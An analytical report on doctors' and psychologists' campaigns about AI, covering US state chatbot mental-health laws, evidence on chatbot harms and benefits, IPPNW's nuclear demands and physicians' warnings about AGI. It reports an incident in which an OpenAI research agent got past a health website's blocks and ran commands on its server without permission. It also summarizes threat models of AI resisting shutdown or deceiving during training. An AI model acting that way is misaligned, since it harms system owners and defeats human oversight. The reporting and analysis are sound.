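Doctors' organizations have mostly made similar requests. In *AI chatbots and mental health*, the American Medical Association asks Congress to require disclosure and to stop chatbots from claiming a clinician's licence or abilities. Psychiatrists have also spoken as individuals. In November 2025, Marlynn Wei told a House committee about the possible benefits of chatbots as well as their risks. The next month, Frances, Thoma and McLean (2025) published an open letter on protecting children from chatbots. They argued that President Trump's executive orders prohibited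 both federal and state regulation of large AI companies. States nevertheless passed many more chatbot laws in 2026.

Paediatricians made their clearest contribution before ChatGPT existed. In October 2021 the American Academy of Pediatrics joined child psychiatrists and children's hospitals in declaring a national emergency in young people's mental health. The crisis helps explain why so many teenagers were looking for support, and its timing means that chatbots cannot have started it.

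Wysa, which sells a mental health chatbot, reports that in a 2026 APA survey, 77% of psychologists said that patients had used AI for support, engagement or a related purpose, and 13% said that patients had formed an intimate or relationship-like connection with a chatbot. These are percentages of psychologists, so one with a single such patient counts the same as one with twenty, and the figures do not show how common either experience is among patients.

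### Therapy laws and companion laws

States have acted faster than Congress, which had still passed no statute on these chatbots by late October 2026. By then, 16 states had 18 laws between them, six aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots and twelve at companion chatbots, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey on an app maker's website.

Illinois has the strictest kind of therapy law, in force since August 2025. A company may not offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers championed the bill, so in this case a professional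 body did help obtain a ban that protects its members' work. Rhode Island copied much of the law in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version the same month.

Nevada forbids AI providers from describing a system as a therapist or doctor, or offering one "specifically programmed" to do a mental health professional's work. Tennessee has banned only advertising that describes a system this way. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and bars companies from selling what users type or using it to target advertisements.

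The therapy laws therefore deal best with products marketed as therapy, and do little for people who confide in general-purpose chatbots.

Companion laws cover more everyday use. New York and California acted first, and the twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to refer those who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, also requires break reminders for children and measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, companies must report on their crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. These reports could give health researchers the regular company data they badly need.

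Garcia campaigned for SB 243 with its author, state senator Steve Padilla. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, withdrew its support because it thought late amendments had made the bill too weak. The APA had cited the group's surveys of teenagers, so part of the professional evidence came from campaigners.

California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, which requires companion chatbot companies to have independent child safety audits and lets a child who suffers actual harm sue (WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026)). But on 30 September Newsom vetoed SB 903, Padilla's bill on AI therapy. Padilla wanted AI to support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy, Ibarra reported in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (2026). Newsom thought the restrictions were too broad, partly because professionals would have had to approve even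 routine screening results (Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026)). He invited legislators to try again.

Newsom accepted strict duties on products that children use but rejected a broader requirement for approval by licensed professionals.

### How strong the evidence is

In October 2026 researchers met in North Carolina for the first conference of the AI Psychological Research Coalition, which Prinstein had helped to convene. "We are in a public health emergency", Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute told them, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). The institute, a partner in the event, is a campaign organization best known for its warnings about catastrophic AI risk. Prinstein's own survey of more than 2,000 middle school children in one state had a more modest finding, that about two to four children in each classroom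 would rather talk to an AI than to another child.

The best-known figures on distress come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

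Those numbers measure how many people in danger a chatbot company could help or harm, but they aren't evidence that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. About 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, so any service this large will have many such users. OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide, up from 77%. More than 170 clinicians had helped with the work. The improvement is encouraging, but the company chose the test, and a 9% failure rate in such conversations is still serious.

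The individual cases are the most disturbing evidence of harm. Chat records can show exactly what a vulnerable person read before a death, evidence that researchers studying social media rarely had. But the families' lawyers select the passages that support their case in a lawsuit, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot. The cases are strong evidence that the products can respond dangerously, but much weaker evidence of how often they cause serious harm.

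In its November advisory, the American Psychological Association cites a survey in which 33% of teenagers said they would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person. Such a survey cannot show whether these teenagers turned to AI because they were already lonely, or lost touch with friends because they spent so much time with it.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI came closer to testing causation. They randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or with one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less. But participants chose how much to use it, so this is only an association. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, and it excluded children,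 the group politicians worry about most.

The evidence of benefit is better for a chatbot built as therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot, which the researchers had trained on therapy dialogues written with experts, and half went on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot.

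That is a worthwhile difference, but people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so the trial could not separate the effect of the chatbot's therapy from that of hope and attention. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in more than two dozen times, either because a participant seemed at risk or because Therabot had given a bad reply. The result supports a supervised, purpose-built chatbot but provides little evidence about an unsupervised, general-purpose one.

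In another study, the psychologist and AI entrepreneur S. Gabe Hatch asked therapists and ChatGPT to respond in writing to invented scenes from couples therapy. The 830 people who rated the responses scored ChatGPT's higher overall, including on empathy. But they judged only single replies to fictional couples. A sycophantic chatbot would also give pleasant replies, so these ratings may miss sycophancy, the problem that worries psychologists most.

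Even a health organization's chatbot can give bad advice. The National Eating Disorders Association suspended Tessa in 2023 after the chatbot gave users tips on losing weight.

### Do bans leave people without care?

Critics of the therapy laws argue that the laws protect therapists' jobs and leave patients with nothing. Removing a cheap alternative does not increase the number of therapists, and Hatch points out that a therapist who gives one-hour sessions can see at most 40 people a week. The APA's own advisory attributes chatbot use partly to a shortage of providers, especially in rural areas, and to a health system that discourages them from accepting insurance.

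Illinois offers some support for this criticism. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the therapy app Ash had stopped serving people there. Its makers, who have a commercial interest, told would-be users that the state had banned apps like theirs while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. Their complaint has merit, because people in Illinois can still tell ChatGPT about their depression, and the law deters the companies most likely to hire clinicians and run trials.

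Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, makes a broader objection for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies. Nearly 100 state bills address chatbot safety, and she warns of moral panic and a patchwork of rules. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Crisis referrals and disclosure fit her test quite well. Parental controls help less when a teenager, like many in Prinstein's survey, uses a chatbot for reasons they would not tell their parents.

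Defenders of the bans can reply that a shortage of care does not make an untested treatment safe. Bad therapy can make someone worse or lead them to put off getting help. Licensed therapists have training, a duty to report danger and a board that can revoke their licence, while a person harmed by an app may find only a disclaimer of responsibility. The Therabot trial supports this argument too, because its staff had to correct the chatbot even though experts had helped to train it.

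This reply justifies requiring proof that AI therapy works before a company sells it, but it does not justify the Illinois rule. That rule depends on who conducts the therapy, so it would apply even to an AI that had outperformed ordinary care in several large trials.

The APA's position is easier to defend than the Illinois law because it asks regulators to assess the tools by evidence. A chatbot that passes would be a harder test of the APA's motives, because psychologists who have asked for trials would then have to accept that some people can get good treatment without them.

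## Physicians' warnings about catastrophic AI risk

Doctors who warn that AI could kill millions of people have to argue about the future. They have no patients to describe, while psychologists who campaign about chatbots can name teenagers who died and quote what they had been reading. Five health researchers and campaigners made an early version of the doctors' argument in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

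### A call for a moratorium

Frederik Federspiel, Ruth Mitchell, Asha Asokan, Carlos Umaña and David McCoy wrote in *BMJ Global Health* that health journals had mostly discussed AI's benefits or its mistakes in clinics. They wanted colleagues to consider how AI could damage health by changing society. Mitchell, Asokan and Umaña listed IPPNW as an affiliation.

They described three threats from the misuse of existing AI. Companies and governments could use it to sort huge amounts of personal data, aim political messages at individuals and watch whole populations. The paper cited China's social credit system and a count of 75 countries expanding AI surveillance. Armies could put it in weapons that find and attack people without human supervision, and a single shipping container might hold a million small armed drones. Employers could use it to replace workers, with projected losses of tens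 to hundreds of millions of jobs within a decade.

Doctors know most about the last step in each of these scenarios, the effect on health. Research links unemployment to depression, heavy drinking and suicide, but the job projections came from other fields, and their very wide range shows how little anyone knew about the earlier steps. Surveillance harms health mainly through its effects on elections, policing and repression, which political scientists are better placed to assess.

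They argued that AGI could be dangerous even if nobody misused it. A machine that could do every task a person can do could also rewrite its own code. Each improvement might make it better at the next one, until it could get around its designers' limits and pursue its own purposes. If people had connected it to the internet, vehicles and weapons by then, it could attack them or use up resources they depend on, whether or not it intended harm. They accepted that AGI might instead stay under control or coexist peacefully with people. They cited a survey in which participants put the chance of AGI arriving between 2040 and 2065 at 50%, and 18% expected it to be an existential catastrophe.

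All this makes a disaster conceivable but gives very little indication of how likely one is. The paper therefore appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that people should guard against a serious harm without waiting for certainty. It called for a moratorium on developing self-improving AGI until effective regulation was in place.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had already published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The halt the doctors called for had no fixed end and depended on whether a system could improve itself. That is harder to check than how much computing power a system used, and the doctors offered no test for it. Self-improvement already happens in part when a programmer uses AI to write code for the next AI.

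A halt could also lead to deaths. Newton (2026), in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, asks why anyone should wait because of speculation when AI is already helping doctors treat patients. Newton has run a health data company, xCures, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is reasonable. The 2023 proposal would have let hospitals keep the AI they had, so the harm would come from delayed improvements.

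Even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh that cost. Lowering the risk by one in 100,000 would save 80,000 lives on average, given a world population of about eight billion. But nobody knows how much a halt would lower the risk. A halt could even raise it if only the more careful companies obeyed and others took the lead. Newton is right that the danger is speculative, but that alone does not settle whether to slow down.

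*The Guardian* reported the article the day after it came out, but it seems to have made less of an impression on other doctors. In *Artificial general intelligence*, Armitage (2025) wrote that health professionals had given "almost no regard" to the threat from AGI, and the 2023 article was not among his 22 references.

US Senator Hickenlooper has since raised the idea of stopping AI from improving itself, in a November letter in which he did not mention doctors.

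### What IPPNW asks for now

Mitchell, a neurosurgeon, now chairs IPPNW's board, but the federation's position on AI is much narrower than that of the article she helped to write. IPPNW makes two demands on its AI page: that the nine nuclear-armed states keep AI out of their nuclear command and control systems, and that nobody turn to nuclear power to supply AI's electricity. It does not call for a moratorium on AGI there.

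The first demand is based on past false alarms, in which faulty equipment, bad weather or poor communications made it seem that an attack was under way. IPPNW argues that people prevented disaster by ignoring protocol or refusing to complete an order, and that a machine making a snap decision might not do the same. Faster AI weapons would also leave leaders less time to think.

AI in nuclear command is a real danger even without AGI, because an ordinary program could misread a radar signal. But International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) also attributes the world's survival to luck, which suggests that human control has not been very safe either. Software that helped officers recognize false alarms could in principle reduce the risk. IPPNW advocates abolishing nuclear weapons and keeping them under human control until then.

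IPPNW (2024), in a submission on autonomous weapons, supported national laws and binding international agreements on AI in nuclear command, and a "permanent firewall" between the two technologies. The federation has since struggled to keep a consistent position. In July 2026, it helped bring together Nobel laureates at the Pope's summer residence to discuss AI and nuclear war. In IPPNW's press release *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Mitchell says the integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems is well under way. She concludes that "since that process cannot be reversed, we must eliminate nuclear weapons".

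A firewall can work only if the process is still reversible, in which case Mitchell has overstated the case for abolition. In their Rome Declaration, the laureates also called for negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons. They want a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear operations, according to Clarke (2026) in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Such a treaty would be weaker than a firewall, because a government could easily describe its own plans as careful.

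Governments have accepted a small part of this. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not binding, and it leaves both countries free to use AI in the warning systems that would inform the decision. It's hard to see the doctors' influence in the agreement, since military officers have their own reasons for not wanting to give that decision to AI.

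Physicians for Social Responsibility, IPPNW's American affiliate, has followed the same path. *AI in Nuclear Weapons* (Kelly, 2024), written for the group, examines how AI could destabilize the American arsenal. Both organizations have connected AI to their decades of work on nuclear weapons, so they can speak with some authority and use their existing contacts. IPPNW's October newsletter, *Vital Signs* (2026), describes renewed dialogue in Russia and China. But it does not address the danger that the 2023 authors called existential, a machine that escapes human control.

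### Armitage's coalition

Armitage wants health professionals to address that danger directly. In the longer version of his argument, published in September 2025, he covers misuse as well as loss of control. People could use AGI to alter patients' records, interfere with hospital monitors or turn the public against vaccines.

A system that escapes control could cause harm without hating anyone. If asked to control infectious disease, it might quarantine everyone, since people who never meet cannot infect each other. Power and resources would be useful for whatever goal it had, and it would have a reason to resist being switched off. It might also behave well during training but differently after release. It could run at digital speed, copy itself and improve its own code. Armitage therefore thinks that it could soon far exceed human intelligence, and that people would then probably be unable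 to correct it.

His coalition would connect AI safety researchers with public health. Researchers would work on controlling the systems, while doctors would explain to politicians and the public what failure would mean for people's health. The coalition would also write guidelines and press for regulation. IPPNW did something similar when it described nuclear blasts in terms of burns and hospital beds. But the Boston doctors could start from published figures, because a blast of a given size does predictable damage. There are no such figures for a superintelligence, so a doctor would have to invent both the scenario and the casualties.

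The forecasts in the article are out of date. Armitage reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance of AGI by 2047, thirteen years sooner than they had expected in 2022. They gave an even chance of full automation of labour only by 2116, down from 2164. The first forecast was for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the second was for machines that could do every job. These are nearly the same thing, yet the answers were 69 years apart, so the survey was unreliable even when it was new. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and a doctor who quoted 2047 to a legislator today would be using a three-year-old estimate.

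His description of existing AI became outdated just as quickly. In September 2025 he wrote that current systems had "little or no autonomy". Nine months later an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government server that nobody had asked it to enter. The mistake helps his case, because the problem appeared sooner than he expected, but it also shows how hard it is for a medical campaign to describe a technology its members do not build.

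### Is preventing catastrophe a doctor's duty?

Some campaigns go further than Armitage and argue that doctors are obliged to act. The *AMA Journal of Ethics*, whose articles are not AMA policy, discussed this question in August 2025, using nuclear war as its example. The argument starts from the familiar point that no health service could cope with a nuclear war. Since doctors are supposed to prevent illness and death as well as treat patients, the argument is that they must work to prevent the war, for the sake of people abroad as well as at home.

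The same reasoning could apply to AI, but two of its premises are weaker there. The first is that the catastrophe is possible. Opponents can still doubt that humans could lose control of AI at all, whereas nuclear explosions have happened, so opponents can dispute only how bad a nuclear war would be. The second is that there is some way to prevent the catastrophe, which a duty to prevent it presupposes. Doctors in the 1980s could support specific measures such as a halt to nuclear testing, but AI researchers disagree about what would work.

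Arvaniti Sotiropoulou (2026) makes a more traditional argument in *The medical responsibility in IPPNW according to Hippocratic ethos*. She describes peace as the health of the international community and argues that doctors can follow their calling only in peacetime, but doctors have always worked in wars. She also repeats the claim that the world has had more than 14,000 wars since 3600 BC and only 292 years of peace. Those numbers come from an imaginary calculation that the American editor Norman Cousins published in the 1950s, which later writers mistook for research. Readers may be less likely to suspect such an error because she is a doctor, although her medical training did not help her catch it.

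The main objection to treating such warnings as a professional duty is that a doctor's duty is to patients, not to humanity as a whole. A doctor owes special care to someone who has come for help, shared private information and agreed to treatment, and no doctor has that relationship with everyone. The physician Thomas Huddle argued in 2011 that political advocacy is a matter for doctors as citizens, and that making it a professional obligation would commit the whole profession to contested political goals. On that view, a doctor who worries about AI has the same duty as any other worried citizen.

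Defenders of these warnings can cite the profession's own pledge, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Geneva, in which doctors promise to put their patient's health first and also dedicate their lives to the service of humanity. Public health doctors have always worked for people they never meet. The pledge is a better answer than the argument that patients are part of humanity and would die with everyone else, because that argument would also give doctors a duty to prevent earthquakes and asteroid strikes.

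The pledge doesn't define how much service physicians owe humanity. Russell Gruen, Steven Pearson and Troyen Brennan proposed a sensible limit in *JAMA* in 2004. They treated action on problems close to patient care, such as access to treatment, as a professional obligation, and action on remote influences on health, including global ones, as an aspiration. Catastrophic AI risk belongs in the second group. A medical board could reasonably discipline a doctor for ignoring a faulty AI tool on the ward, but not for never having thought about superintelligence.

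Unlike individual doctors, professional bodies already have staff who study policy and talk to legislators, so they could look into catastrophic risk without taking anyone away from a clinic. An association would still need to persuade its members, and a doctor who reads the evidence and finds it unconvincing has not broken any duty.

### One sentence for doctors to sign

Physicians for AI Safety avoids most of this argument by asking for very little. Armitage, one of its three founders, described the group in a letter inviting another doctor to sign its statement. The group launched in September 2026. Any physician, trainee doctor or medical student in any country may sign the statement.

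Armitage names one signatory, Ira Helfand, an American emergency doctor and former co-president of IPPNW. Naming him connects the new campaign with the old one. Armitage tells the letter's recipient that a well-known name would help persuade colleagues who are unsure whether AI is their concern. He adds that the statement does not oppose AI in general and that many of the group's members use AI in their work.

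The signatories want "preventing severe harm from AI" to be "a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war". Their wording is plainly modelled on the one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy organization, published on 30 May 2023. Leading AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed that statement. It was meant to help people who found it difficult to voice their concern about the most severe risks, and Armitage similarly hopes to make it easier for doctors to do so.

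The 2023 signatories spoke of "mitigating" a risk of extinction, while the doctors speak of "preventing" harm, which is more ambitious. But "severe harm" is a much lower bar than extinction. Doctors who think extinction is science fiction could therefore sign, as could a psychiatrist thinking of a patient who had become psychotic while using a chatbot.

This should bring in more signatures, but a legislator will learn less from each one. Armitage wants the statement to show that many physicians see advanced AI as a threat to public health, yet the sentence mentions neither advanced AI nor health. He also says people can sign without endorsing any particular forecast or policy. He is right about policy but less so about forecasts, because nobody can rank a danger with pandemics without some idea of how likely it is.

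Readers can easily confuse the group with the medical establishment. Six physician organizations, including the AMA and the American College of Physicians, issued a separate statement about AI in patient care after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. praised AI's second opinions. Blog for Iowa, a political blog that printed Armitage's letter on 4 October, wrongly reported that the group had made its statement "with six prominent physician organizations". The blog also presented the group as part of the reaction to Kennedy's speech on 29 September. In the letter, Armitage instead attributes the timing to an announcement that the Australian prime minister had made five days before that speech.

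### The Australian health portal

On 24 September Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. The transcript, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), puts the incident on 18 June, which was already the 19th in Canberra. (The Associated Press report carried by ABC News gives 18 July, apparently by mistake.)

OpenAI's researchers asked an internal model to study public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a reconstruction from documents tabled in parliament, the model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site blocked it repeatedly,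 but the model found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back.

OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or deleted anything. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the information "not particularly sensitive". He compared the site's security to a fence that was not very high, but he was worried that the agent had climbed it when "it wasn't asked to".

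The delay in reporting was almost as worrying as the break-in. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. It told the Australians on 10 September, in an email to an address where the public reports security flaws. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Australia's security agencies had not noticed anything. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for both what its models had done and how it had responded.

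Armitage's letter describes the break-in accurately, but he goes further than the incident supports when he concludes that AI which companies can't dependably keep in check is already able to get at "health infrastructure". The agent reached a website of spending totals, and nobody's treatment depended on it. An agent that did the same on a hospital network could hurt people, but this incident showed only that such an agent could get past a weak defence.

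The incident did little damage, but it is still useful evidence about loss of control. The agent had a harmless task, met a refusal and treated the refusal as an obstacle, which is the behaviour Armitage had described in theory. But it was a research system with fewer safeguards, and there is no sign that it hid anything or resisted being stopped.

The break-in has had a more visible effect on lawmaking than the doctors' statement. Albanese set up a taskforce, referred the matter to a parliamentary committee on AI and said the findings would shape his government's planned AI standards. He presented the break-in as an example of why his government was already moving to set standards, so it strengthened an existing plan. Information Age reports that the government intends to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. Physicians for AI Safety cited the disclosure to recruit members but did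 not bring it about.

### What doctors know about AI risk

Critics can object that doctors aren't qualified to judge whether AI will escape human control. Armitage's reply in May 2025 was weak. He argued that AGI threatens public health and that doctors "accordingly" have substantial credibility in warning about it. But an asteroid would also threaten public health, and that wouldn't qualify doctors to calculate its orbit. In the same essay he wrote that a superintelligence "would almost certainly disable its own 'off switch'". By September he was warning only that AGI might resist attempts to shut it down, which is easier to defend.

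Doctors can rely on outside experts, as IPPNW has done. In January 2025 it held a webinar on AI and nuclear weapons with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. They made the technical claims more credible. But both were already known for warning about AI, while other distinguished researchers, such as Yann LeCun, think fears of extinction are badly mistaken. Doctors who cannot judge the arguments will also be unable to judge which experts to invite, and the audience may mistake the views of those invited for a consensus.

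Doctors' more useful knowledge is of how to handle a product whose dangers nobody fully understands. Armitage mentions their experience of balancing innovation with safety under uncertainty, but does not develop the point. In medicine, the manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe, and tests it on a few people before many. Trials have rules for stopping early. Under American law, a drug company has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected side effect. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about a break-in it had already recorded, and then did so through a public inbox. Doctors can explain why that is too slow without knowing how the model works.

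In a drug trial, however, a bad drug harms the volunteers, and doctors can stop before it reaches anyone else. The 2023 paper and Armitage warn of a system that could spread beyond its test and prevent people from stopping it. A cautious trial would protect the public from that danger only if engineers could first guarantee that the system would stay contained.

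## Whether the conditions of earlier campaigns hold for AI

Armitage models his proposed campaign on IPPNW, but some of the problems that health workers now raise about AI look more like tobacco than nuclear war. The table compares six campaigns on the conditions that seem to have helped or hindered them. The entries are judgements, and a few were hard to decide.

| | Nuclear war | Tobacco | Climate | Clinical AI | Chatbots | Catastrophic AI risk |
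|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Countable victims** | Yes for past bombings; modelled for a future war | Yes, from death records | Only as estimates for whole populations | Some; refused claims are easier to count than injuries | Known individual deaths, but disputed causes and no reliable total | None |
| **Expertise that belongs to medicine** | Burns, radiation sickness, hospital capacity | What causes the disease | Effects of heat and dirty air | Most of the subject | Distress and child development | Outbreaks and hospital capacity; very little on loss of control |
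| **A specific demand** | A halt to testing, later a treaty | Taxes, advertising bans, smoke-free places | Clear on coal plants, vague on total emissions | Clinicians to review insurers' refusals; outside audits | Disclosure, crisis referrals, evidence for therapy claims | Mostly a general statement of priority |
| **A counterpart in the rival state** | Chazov, who had access to Soviet leaders | Unnecessary for national laws | Useful | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Nobody of similar standing so far |
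| **Independence from the industry** | Strong | Strong at the Royal College, weak at the AMA | Fairly strong | Weak, as doctors use AI and compete with it | Mixed, as therapists compete with chatbots | Fairly strong, though many members use AI at work |
| **A result to credit to the campaign** | A small part in the test halt; a larger one in the ban treaty | The evidence behind taxes and lawsuits | A share in closing Ontario's coal plants | State laws on insurers | A share in the Illinois therapy law | None yet |

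Doctors have achieved most when they knew something legislators didn't and asked for something legislators could vote on. California's doctors did both on insurers' software, as did Ontario's on coal. Countable victims matter less than one might expect. The AMA stayed close to the tobacco companies while lung cancer killed tens of thousands of Americans a year, whereas Ontario closed its coal plants based on estimates of harm. Six cases are too few to prove any of this, and the conditions tend to occur together because people who understand a harm find it easier to propose a remedy.

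British research on public opinion also suggests that specific demands help. *UK Compass* surveyed British adults in December 2025 and had them rate five policy messages about AI moment by moment. The messages that scored highest named who was responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Hopeful messages without a named actor or a plan scored well at first, but their ratings collapsed when people thought about them. The statement that Physicians for AI Safety asks doctors to sign names neither a responsible party nor a remedy. The group will need a more specific demand when a legislator asks what to do.

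Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, go further and argue that messages about extinction have failed to keep people mobilized for long. They attribute this partly to people's reluctance to think about death and most people's poor grasp of exponential growth. They recommend that campaigners talk about concrete harms instead, which would suit doctors on every AI topic except catastrophic risk.

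### What Hiroshima taught doctors

The Boston doctors who modelled a nuclear attack in 1962 could draw on the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Hiroshima was a precedent for the claim that hospitals would fail when people most needed them. John Hersey reported that 65 of the city's 150 doctors were dead and most of the others were hurt, and that 1,654 of its 1,780 nurses were dead or too badly injured to work.

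Doctors never knew how likely a nuclear war was, though. Expected deaths are the chance of a war multiplied by the number of people it would kill, and medicine could help estimate only the second figure. So the analogy with AI does not fail simply because an AI catastrophe is a forecast. The nuclear campaign's estimates have also come to rely less on medicine. The medical editors' 2023 famine warning, for example, relied on models of climate and crops.

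The analogy fails for loss of control because doctors can supply neither figure. This is a bigger problem than the lack of vivid images, although Armitage concedes that the risks of AI are less "immediately visceral" than nuclear explosions.

Health campaigners have usually been able to learn from harm that happened elsewhere. The United States tightened its drug laws in 1962, after thalidomide had injured thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a doctor at the FDA, had refused to approve the drug for sale in the United States. Governments could learn from a limited AI disaster in the same way, but if AI caused human extinction, no government would be left to learn from it.

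### Biological weapons

Doctors have the most to offer on AI-assisted biological weapons, because these weapons would cause disease. An attacker would have to choose a pathogen, obtain or make it, grow enough of it and release it. Once people fell ill, hospitals would have to recognize the outbreak, isolate patients and keep them alive while others worked on a vaccine, and clinicians have experience of this last stage.

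Clinicians know much less about how far AI helps with the earlier stages. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The result is worrying, but growing a virus also takes manual skill and access to materials, which a written test can't measure. A family doctor has no special ability to interpret this result. Campaigners who want to speak about the whole chain of events need virologists and people who test AI models as well as clinicians.

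In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB seized the hospital records, but the pathologists Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg kept their own notes and tissue samples. In 1993 they published evidence that the victims had inhaled the bacteria, which pointed to a leak from a nearby military laboratory. Recognizing this evidence required a pathologist's expertise, but secrecy delayed its publication for fourteen years.

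Doctors can also ask for specific measures against biological weapons. Governments could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences, and they could pay hospitals to test unexplained pneumonia quickly. Faster testing would help in natural epidemics even if AI adds little to the danger, much as closing coal plants helped people's lungs whatever happened to the climate. None of these measures would restrain an AI system that had escaped its developers' control.

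### Governments, companies and hospitals

IPPNW had to influence only a few people. A Soviet leader could stop nuclear tests by giving an order, and scientists abroad could use seismometers to check that they had stopped. By contrast, private companies build most of the leading AI systems, and some let anyone download their models. An American president would probably need a new law to stop a company from training a model, and no instrument detects a training run from another continent.

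Private ownership also gives campaigners some openings they did not have with warheads. Companies need customers and insurers, and families can sue them, as the parents of teenagers who used chatbots have done. Governments have also long made companies prove that their products are safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults on several ways of governing advanced AI. "Regulation like pharmaceuticals" had the second-highest support, just behind slow and heavily regulated development in general. The exact ranking deserves some caution because the institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and respondents read a description of the technology's possible benefits and risks before answering. Still, the public already likes the idea of drug-style rules, and doctors who propose them would be speaking on a subject they understand.

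Doctors' relationship with the industry is also very different, because many now use AI to write up patients' notes and their hospitals pay for it. This gives them direct experience of where the tools fail, which the Boston doctors never had with hydrogen bombs. It also gives them reasons to be lenient with a supplier or to exaggerate a competitor's faults.

Tobacco campaigners dealt with conflicts of interest by keeping their distance from the industry, which is impractical with AI companies whose products help to treat patients. The drug industry is a better precedent. A 2010 American law requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they pay doctors, and the government publishes the figures. Medical associations and campaign groups could publish any income from AI companies without waiting for a law.

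### A Chinese counterpart

When Lown and Chazov began their campaign, they had already done years of joint research, and Chazov had access to Brezhnev. American and Chinese doctors would struggle to reproduce either advantage. When their governments renewed a science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China from its restricted health databases. These decisions discourage the kind of joint work that usually leads to friendships like Lown and Chazov's.

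A Chinese doctor who spoke freely could also be punished at home. Li Wenliang, an eye specialist in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a dangerous new illness in December 2019, and the police reprimanded him for spreading false statements. The authorities withdrew the reprimand only after he had died of COVID-19. A doctor with official backing would be safer, but critics would say he spoke for his government, as they said of Chazov.

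Even a well-connected Chinese doctor might add less credibility than Chazov did. Chinese people trust their doctors, and in *Investigating the Relationships Between Public Health Literacy and Public Trust in Physicians*, 74% of respondents trusted physicians' ability to treat COVID-19. But Chinese people also report high trust in other sources on AI. In Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), 87% of Chinese respondents trusted scientists or AI researchers to tell the truth about generative AI. For chief executives, the figure was 83% in China and 27% in the United States. Some Chinese respondents may have given the answers they thought safe, but these figures suggest that people worried about AI already have other sources they trust.

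AI scientists already have their own channel between China and the West, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where researchers including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio have met since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The dialogues are more like the link between the physicists Velikhov and von Hippel than like IPPNW, and doctors have no obvious way to improve on them.

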